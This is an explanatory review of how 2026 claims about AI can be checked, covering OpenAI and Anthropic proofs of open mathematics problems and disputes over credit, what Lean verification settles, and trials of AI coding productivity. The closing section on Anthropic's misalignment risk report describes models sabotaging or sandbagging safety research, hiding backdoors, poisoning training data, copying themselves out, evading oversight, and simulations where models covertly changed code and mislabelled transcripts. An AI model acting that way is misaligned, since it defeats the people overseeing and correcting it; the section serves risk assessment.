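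AI systems did later solve previously unsolved Erdős problems, but it is hard to judge how impressive this is. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open research problems asks whether these problems were significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that mathematics has many open problems that nobody has worked on directly for years. A problem may therefore have stayed open for decades because few people were interested in it, rather than because experts tried and failed to solve it.

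### Ten results in August 2026

OpenAI was more careful with its next big claim. On 20 May 2026 it announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected the number to grow only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later put δ at 0.014. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI first sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, and nine of them, including Bloom, signed a 19-page companion paper.

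At the start of August, OpenAI published ten results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to an internal version of Astra, the model OpenAI released a month later. OpenAI's staff used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a version of each proof that Lean could check. OpenAI said the tokens used to find the solutions cost about $2,000. As worded, that figure excludes any problems the model failed to solve, and OpenAI described the ten as "a selection". The Washington Post (2026) had reported in June that mathematicians often got uneven results when they used such tools themselves and wanted a more open account of how the models work.

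The original announcement said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that mathematicians soon objected. Two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers.

One announcement was about sphere packing, the problem of how much of a space identical balls can fill without overlapping. Nobody knows the answer in spaces with a thousand or more dimensions, so mathematicians try to prove upper limits on it. OpenAI's paper lowered the best known limit. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that the paper presented it as OpenAI's own.

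The other result was in group theory, which studies collections of operations that can be combined, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. OpenAI's paper proved that at least one group isn't. The key step combined ideas from two papers that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology had co-written, one from 2016 and one from 2019. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first, then found it less novel than it had seemed. He argued that the two earlier papers showed mathematicians had not been stuck on the problem.

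Most readers would take "no progress on the main result" to mean that humans had run out of ideas, which was false. The phrase might still be defended as literally true of soficity, since neither paper had produced a non-sofic group.

### The charge of misconduct

Miller accused OpenAI of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and said the pattern pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio, by contrast, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the soficity paper, and blamed "the big PR machine" for the inaccurate announcement.

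OpenAI changed the sentence that mentioned a decade without progress. It also accepted responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which Miller and Fournier-Facio were not disputing. On authorship, OpenAI argues in its post that a person who claimed to have written a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced. That is a reasonable rule for dividing credit between OpenAI's staff and its model, but it doesn't address Miller's complaint, which was about credit for the earlier human work.

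US federal policy on research misconduct covers federally funded work, so it serves here only as a standard for comparison. Under the policy, plagiarism is misconduct if someone commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error is excluded. A missing citation in a paper of nearly 250 pages, drafted with a model, is weak evidence of intent. Recklessness is a more plausible charge, because OpenAI made a historical claim about ten problems in several fields and specialists found the claim to be wrong within days.

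The way OpenAI checked its results may have contributed. Human experts had read the proof in May, but in August, as noze notes, the guarantee of correctness came from Lean. Lean only checks that a proof is correct, whereas a specialist in sphere packing would have had a good chance of recognising Miller's argument.

### What a formal proof settles

To check a proof in Lean, someone first writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's language, then a proof in steps small enough for the program to verify. A small core program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It applies the same test whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true unless the kernel has a bug. People can guard against such bugs by running the proof through a second, independently written checker.

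Lean checks a proof of the statement as written, and its definitions sometimes differ from ordinary usage. For example, it defines division by zero as 0, and for whole numbers starting from zero it defines 2 − 3 as 0. Someone who overlooks such a convention can write a statement that looks like a famous problem but is much easier, or is false for a trivial reason. A person who knows the subject therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. This usually takes far less work than reading the proof, because they only have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

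Anyone can use a single command in Lean to list every axiom on which a theorem depends. This lets them rule out an extra assumption equivalent to the conclusion, which some readers worry could be hidden in a proof with a million lines.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new. If GPT-5 had written Lean proofs for the ten Erdős problems in October 2025, Lean could have accepted them all and Weil's claim would still have been wrong. A formal proof also doesn't record where its ideas came from or how much people helped the model. These were the main questions in OpenAI's next announcement.

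### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI model had found, provided it survived further scrutiny. The proof came with a Lean version, so outsiders could check the mathematics themselves.

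OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company set an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes solution 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

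OpenAI's staff gave the agents some direction. They told different groups to try to prove or disprove the statement. After another group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), they moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's Codex tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. None of this supplied the proof, and most of the credit for finding it belongs to the model.

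The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* doubted whether the result qualified for the Clay Institute's prize, because an outside force acts on the fluid in OpenAI's proof. It also took the company's decision not to claim the money as a sign that OpenAI had doubts. Neither argument is strong. The institute's official description has four versions of the problem, and the two that require proof of a breakdown, C and D, allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's proof establishes both. The company could have had other reasons not to claim the money, since the prize is smaller than what it spent on computing and the institute's rules require publication and a two-year wait.

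#### Where did the ideas come from?

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, raised a more serious objection. He had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. On 15 August they had a breakthrough. Rumours spread, and they learned that an OpenAI team was working on a similar problem with a similar approach.

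Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of what followed. Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt, and eventually learned that it had done so after news of his work reached the company. He also asked whether the model had been trained on his Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI said the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

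OpenAI says in its post that its researchers and agents did not see any of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before that work was released, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but it considers this unlikely. It also says that the proofs differ significantly. Alpöge and Buckmaster solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, and OpenAI's agents solved one without. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were the first to solve the version with the force.

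The difference between the Euler results is good evidence against simple copying. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that the model had learned something helpful from the drafts, and only OpenAI has the training records that could settle that. The rumour also helped OpenAI. The company had heard that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it says this was part of why it tried them. Spending millions of dollars on a problem is easier to justify if a competitor seems to have just solved it.

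The origin of the rumour is also unclear. Sam Altman said that it came from the internet, but Peter Woit, who writes a blog at Columbia University, found no trace of it online from 1 September, when OpenAI says its effort began (*A Modest Proposal*, 2026). He argues that mathematicians should adopt a rule from experimental science by requiring anyone who uses AI agents to get a result to publish the prompts, the dates and a description of the agents and training data.

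Some of Woit's readers disagreed. One wrote that nobody asks human mathematicians to document how they had an idea, and that a proof a computer can verify is already more reproducible than most mathematics. That is a good reply on whether the theorem is true, but OpenAI was also making a claim about its model, and the evidence for that claim is in the records Woit wants to see. Axios also pointed out that researchers need to know whether they can safely use a company's tools for unpublished work when the company may compete with them.

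### The release of 6 October

On 21 September OpenAI reported that the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

The best-known result is about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. The zeta function governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they could lie. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the proof has a Lean version and that someone outside OpenAI reran the Lean check. The formal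 statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the claimed result.

The rest of the collection was less certain. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company had warned in its notes that the unformalized results might contain mistakes. Repairs are common in research mathematics, and three withdrawals out of 372 is low, but specialists had hardly begun to read the results.

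Some results also depended on others. The model's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, a famous question about which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed. An error in either would leave a gap in the proof.

#### How often did the model succeed?

OpenAI also reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a figure that companies rarely publish. The success rate depends on what counts as a success. The second and third counts here come from the percentages that Leech and colleagues give.

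| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution (63% of results) | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof (42% of results) | about 156 | 3.9% |

Leech and colleagues call the 9.3% "insanely impressive" but note that it is lower than the 45% OpenAI announced earlier. The two rates are comparable only if the two lists of problems were about equally hard and OpenAI used the same definition of a solution for both, which has not been established.

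The lists probably differed a lot in size. If the 45% refers to the 100 or so problems that OpenAI had solved by 21 September, the model had attempted only about 220 by then. Expanding the list from 220 problems to 4,000 could lower the success rate considerably without any change in the model, especially if OpenAI had started with the more promising ones. So the drop from 45% to 9.3% isn't evidence that the model got worse or that OpenAI exaggerated in September. But 45% is probably far too high an estimate of the chance that the model will solve a typical open problem.

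Counting failed attempts also raises the estimate of how much computing each result took. OpenAI says that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. But the model made nearly eleven attempts for every result. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each result took about 32 hours' worth, which is still remarkably little for research mathematics. The result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more.

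OpenAI's standards for what it announces changed between August and October. In August it chose ten results, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem, and provided Lean proofs for all of them. In October it published hundreds, most without a complete Lean proof, and promised to add further formal versions as it obtained them. It also set up a procedure for corrections and citations, and committed to better citations and clearer writing. OpenAI was more open about failures in October than in August, but it left far more of the checking to outsiders.

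### What mathematicians asked for

Many mathematicians admired the October results. In a New York Times report, reprinted by The Straits Times as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one of the proofs would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" if a human had done it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had unpacked the proof about the zeta function, unlike other recent AI proofs. One mathematician called the proof's implications "staggering".

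Organised groups were more critical, even before the August results. Scientific American reported that journal editors were receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet, and that mathematicians worried that language models were repeating human ideas without credit. These concerns led to the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), the declaration calls for new principles for research and insists that mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt AI. OpenAI expressed respect for the signers in its August post.

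A second joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, led OpenAI to approach several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead formed an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) explains that members take no money from AI companies and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

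AGMAI began its recommendations in late September by asking AI companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", meaning models that other researchers can't use. It then advised companies that continued anyway on how to release results responsibly, including by giving details of how they had obtained them. OpenAI did not stop testing, and its October post described continued testing of internal models on mathematics as important. In the same post, OpenAI said that it had drawn on the group's advice. It published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

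The next day the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused OpenAI of using AGMAI for legitimacy while ignoring its central premise. The association called the release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

The association was right that OpenAI had not done what AGMAI most wanted. It was less convincing when it rejected the claim that the release advances mathematics. It described the manuscripts as "purporting" to contain solutions but identified no errors, and at least the zeta function result had already passed a computer check. Its stronger argument is that mathematics also depends on people understanding a result, and OpenAI had published far more than people could absorb quickly.

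Later that month, a summit of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry took a more moderate position than a boycott. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the libraries of formal mathematics. It also recommends partnerships with industry, guided by the mathematical community.

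### Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's partial result about the zeta function held the record for only six weeks. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement had asked him whether a proof was still several years away, and that he had advised against being sure of such things any more.

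Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17.4 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that they had confirmed every step with several proof-checkers. The hypothesis is therefore proved, but nobody can yet explain why it is true. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". By contrast, mathematicians could read the manuscripts for most of OpenAI's October results but had no complete Lean proof to confirm them. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

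## Claims that AI speeds up work, tested in trials

Claims that AI speeds up work are hard to check because there is no record of how long the same work would have taken without AI. AI companies therefore tend to announce things they can count, such as how much code their engineers produce or what share of it AI wrote. Researchers who have tried to measure the time saved have mostly found smaller and less certain gains than one might expect from those numbers.

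### What the companies said in 2026

On 22 April Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with a Sonar survey in which programmers and their managers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two figures cover different companies and periods and are defined differently, so both could be right.

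Anthropic went further on 4 June in an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, *When AI builds itself*. They reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. They added that in the second quarter of 2026, "the typical engineer was merging 8× as much ..." as in 2024. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

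Outsiders could test both claims if Anthropic let them repeat the counts and said whether a line that Claude drafted and an engineer rewrote counts as "authored" by Claude. Anthropic would also need to say whether "typical" means the median engineer or an average that a few very heavy users could raise. But a confirmed count wouldn't show that anyone saved time. An engineer could have Claude write 80% of her code and finish no earlier if she spent as long instructing and correcting it as she used to spend typing.

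A week later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had not "written a line of code by hand" in eight months. Anthropic's records could confirm that too. The claim would be about speed only if Cherny also said how many hours he spends directing and reviewing the model's work, and how much work he used to finish in the same time.

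Another Anthropic manager, Fiona Fung, made a more testable claim when she said on a podcast that "coding is no longer the bottleneck." Richmond (2026) covered the podcast on 22 June in *Anthropic Technical Expert*. If Fung is right, another step, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build, now limits how soon software is finished. Writing code faster would then not deliver finished software much sooner, and the amount of code would be a poor measure of progress.

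### What eight times as much code would mean

Anthropic cautioned that the 8× figure overstates the gain. To estimate by how much, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used a standard economic model in which a researcher's output is C^β × O^(1−β), where C is the amount of code, O is everything else the researcher does, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI arrived. If code increases by a factor of M and nothing else changes, output increases by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and half of the time spent on coding, output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

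Kwa found that this result hardly changes if extra code can replace other work more or less easily than the model assumes. It depends more on β, which he had to guess. The same formula gives 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

The bigger problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa divides by a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the 8 to 4.4 and gives a gain in researchers' output of about 2. People also ask AI for code they would not have written by hand, such as a chart of how the tasks in a project depend on one another. His best guess is about 2.5, though he says some of his colleagues disagree.

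Making researchers 2.5 times as productive doesn't make the company 2.5 times as fast, because AI research also depends on computing power. In April, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview put AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress at "well short of" a doubling. That is compatible with the 8× figure that appeared two months later, though far fewer people read system cards than viral essays.

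METR staff later examined this from inside Anthropic, spending 11 weeks reviewing the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

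This is better evidence than a count of lines because it measures results, but readers can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known attempt to measure time directly is METR's trial of early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI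 on each task.

When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the leading models. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked, including on changes reviewers asked for. Because they had defined the tasks before a coin toss decided whether AI was allowed, they could not appear more productive by splitting up a job or writing longer code.

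The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero but was very unlikely to be a 20% time saving. METR (2025) therefore considered the evidence that developers overestimated AI's help stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, and thought about putting the overestimate in the title of its main graph.

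The screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
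- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down.

Most of the possible reasons for the slowdown apply less to other programmers. The participants had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Someone starting a small program or working on unfamiliar code has less of an advantage over a model. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to such programmers, and added that better models might speed up even the developers in the trial. The trial was sound, but it did not show that AI slows programmers down in general.

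### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The table combines its results, reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), with those of the first trial. A negative number means tasks took less time with AI.

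| Developers | Trial began | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast, and even a 38% cut means only 1.6 times as fast. These estimates are much smaller than Anthropic's, but METR believes they are probably too low, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

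More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the reluctance.

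AI agents also made working time harder to measure, since developers often did something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Bowley (2026) complained in *METR's developer productivity research* about posts that nevertheless presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost. Citing the old 19% slowdown as though it described current tools is just as misleading.

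The refusals show that developers valued the tools, but are weak evidence that the tools saved time. Some participants in the first trial said that AI made work less tiring, which could be a good reason to keep using it even if it saves no time.

### More code without much more software

Other trials had found clear gains, mostly on different kinds of work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's first result with a trial in which freelancers finished a self-contained programming task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers did a more complex task. It estimates that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a much larger trial of 4,867 developers at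 Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found an average productivity gain of 26%. But experienced developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, which fits METR's explanation for its slowdown.

The most informative study of 2026 was observational rather than randomised. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records from 718 companies that use software from the firm Jellyfish to track their engineers' work. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at those that had adopted a tool with changes over the same period at those that hadn't yet. The comparison works if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

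Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are bundles of changes sent for review. The number of tasks and projects they finished did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton checked whether the tasks had become bigger, which could have hidden a real gain, and found no sign that they had.

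Much of the extra code was held up in review, which took longer. Reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. This supports Fung's remark about bottlenecks and is a good reason not to treat an increase in code as an equal increase in useful work. But the figures are averages over whole companies, including engineers who rarely used the tools. The data also end in March 2026, before several of the year's strongest models came out.

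Evidence from software marketplaces is consistent with this. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications but no corresponding rise in total use. The need for review may also persist. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

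Combining all these studies into one number would be a mistake. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the literature and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study uses five of them. They conclude that AI coding assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer that holds in every setting.

### The Bun rewrite

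Engineers have also pointed to large projects that they finished quickly with AI. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

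Outsiders have confirmed that the work was done. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz used the public record of changes to count 6,755 commits (saved changes) and about a million lines of Rust over ten days. Sumner also wrote that Claude Code had been running on the new version since June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number that Bun's makers had not yet released, which supports Sumner's account.

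The time saved is much less certain. *The Rustification of Bun* puts the cost of the AI at about $165,000 and reports Sumner's estimate that the rewrite would have taken "a small team of engineers a full year". He knows the program better than anyone, so his estimate deserves some weight, but no team did the work by hand for comparison. He also thought a manual rewrite would have meant freezing bug fixes and new features for the whole year. Bun's developers might therefore never have attempted one, in which case AI made the rewrite possible rather than speeding it up.

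The conditions were unusually good. Claude had a working program to copy, and Bun's large set of existing tests could check the new version because they were written in a third language, TypeScript. Willison pointed to those tests, which many projects lack. The 11 days also don't include everything needed for a public release. In mid-July, the Rust version was available only as a preview, and Bun's latest regular release was still the one from 12 May.

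Bun also illustrates why lines of code are a poor measure. The new version does essentially the same job as the old with almost twice as many lines, so a simple count would record a huge amount of new output.

A single success like this is not a good guide to how long the next big rewrite will take, because engineers are less likely to write about rewrites that fail.

### Why people misjudge the time they save

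People who say that AI makes them twice as fast are comparing the time their work took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's first trial were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but even after weeks of using AI, they thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Experience with a tool is therefore not enough to correct mistaken estimates of the time it saves.

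Reported gains in speed may also overstate gains in the value of people's work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For example, someone who uses AI to build an attractive data display in an hour instead of a week may not have needed the display.

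Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though their work may also differ. The survey probably attracted enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed took part.

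Surveys inside AI companies have the same weakness. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026, according to Kwa, and METR (2026) had found an earlier staff survey too small and too loosely worded to be strong evidence. But it would be wrong to correct such answers by subtracting the 40-percentage-point error found in METR's first trial. That trial had only 16 participants, who used tools from early 2025, and METR knows of no other study that measured both felt and actual speed in the same group.

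### Trials that go out of date

Better trials would help, but they take time, and the work they measure can change quickly. METR collected the data for its first trial between February and June 2025 and published the results in July, which is fast for research. By the end of that year, many developers had moved from asking a model for suggestions to handing whole tasks to agents. According to Kwa's figures, code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Even if much of this is padding, a six-month trial that began in late 2025 would have described a way of working that Anthropic's engineers had already abandoned.

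The result of such a trial would still hold for the tools it tested, but readers make a mistake when they apply it to newer ones. Companies can always respond to an unwelcome result by saying that the next model is better, and in 2025 that response was reasonable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

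METR is now trying a quicker design that lets every participant use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants each had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

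That is a large gain between two models released in the same year, although it comes from a pilot with a single, easily scored task. The design can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. By the time METR published the result, Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2.

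## Anthropic's claim of low misalignment risk and METR's review

Claims that a model is safe are even harder to check than claims that it saves time. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of whether its models, as of 15 July, could cause a catastrophe. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developer and users did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In October, METR reviewed that part and agreed with the rating, but did not think Anthropic had made an adequate case for it.

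### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. It considers the danger that a model working inside an organisation uses its access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model might sabotage safety research or not try hard at it, hide backdoors in code, or corrupt the training data of future models. It might copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. The last two involve damage inside other AI companies and inside governments.

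Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February. In August it raised the rating to "low", though it wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four ratings in Anthropic's August report got worse, but neither rose above "low".

### How the argument works

For each of three kinds of misalignment, Anthropic treats the risk as the product of the chance that a model is misaligned in that way, the harm this would do, and the chance that nobody stops it in time.

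| Kind of misalignment | Chance that the models have it | Harm it would do | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

The first row includes "high" because Anthropic has seen its models misbehave. In July, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some of them from Anthropic, described simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. Anthropic believes that its models do such things because they try too hard to complete a task, and that the harm falls well short of a catastrophe.

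Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking it would have noticed misalignment beyond what has already been observed. Earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe misalignment. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their bad behaviour was easy to notice. It thinks its training is unlikely to produce a model that behaves badly only once people start using it. It also thinks its tests gave signs of misalignment plenty of chances to appear. Anthropic says it has become less confident about the experiments with deliberately misaligned models since the Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's agents.

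Anthropic's claim of low misalignment risk depends largely on what it calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. If the models can't hide misaligned behavior, then failing to find any is good evidence that it isn't happening.

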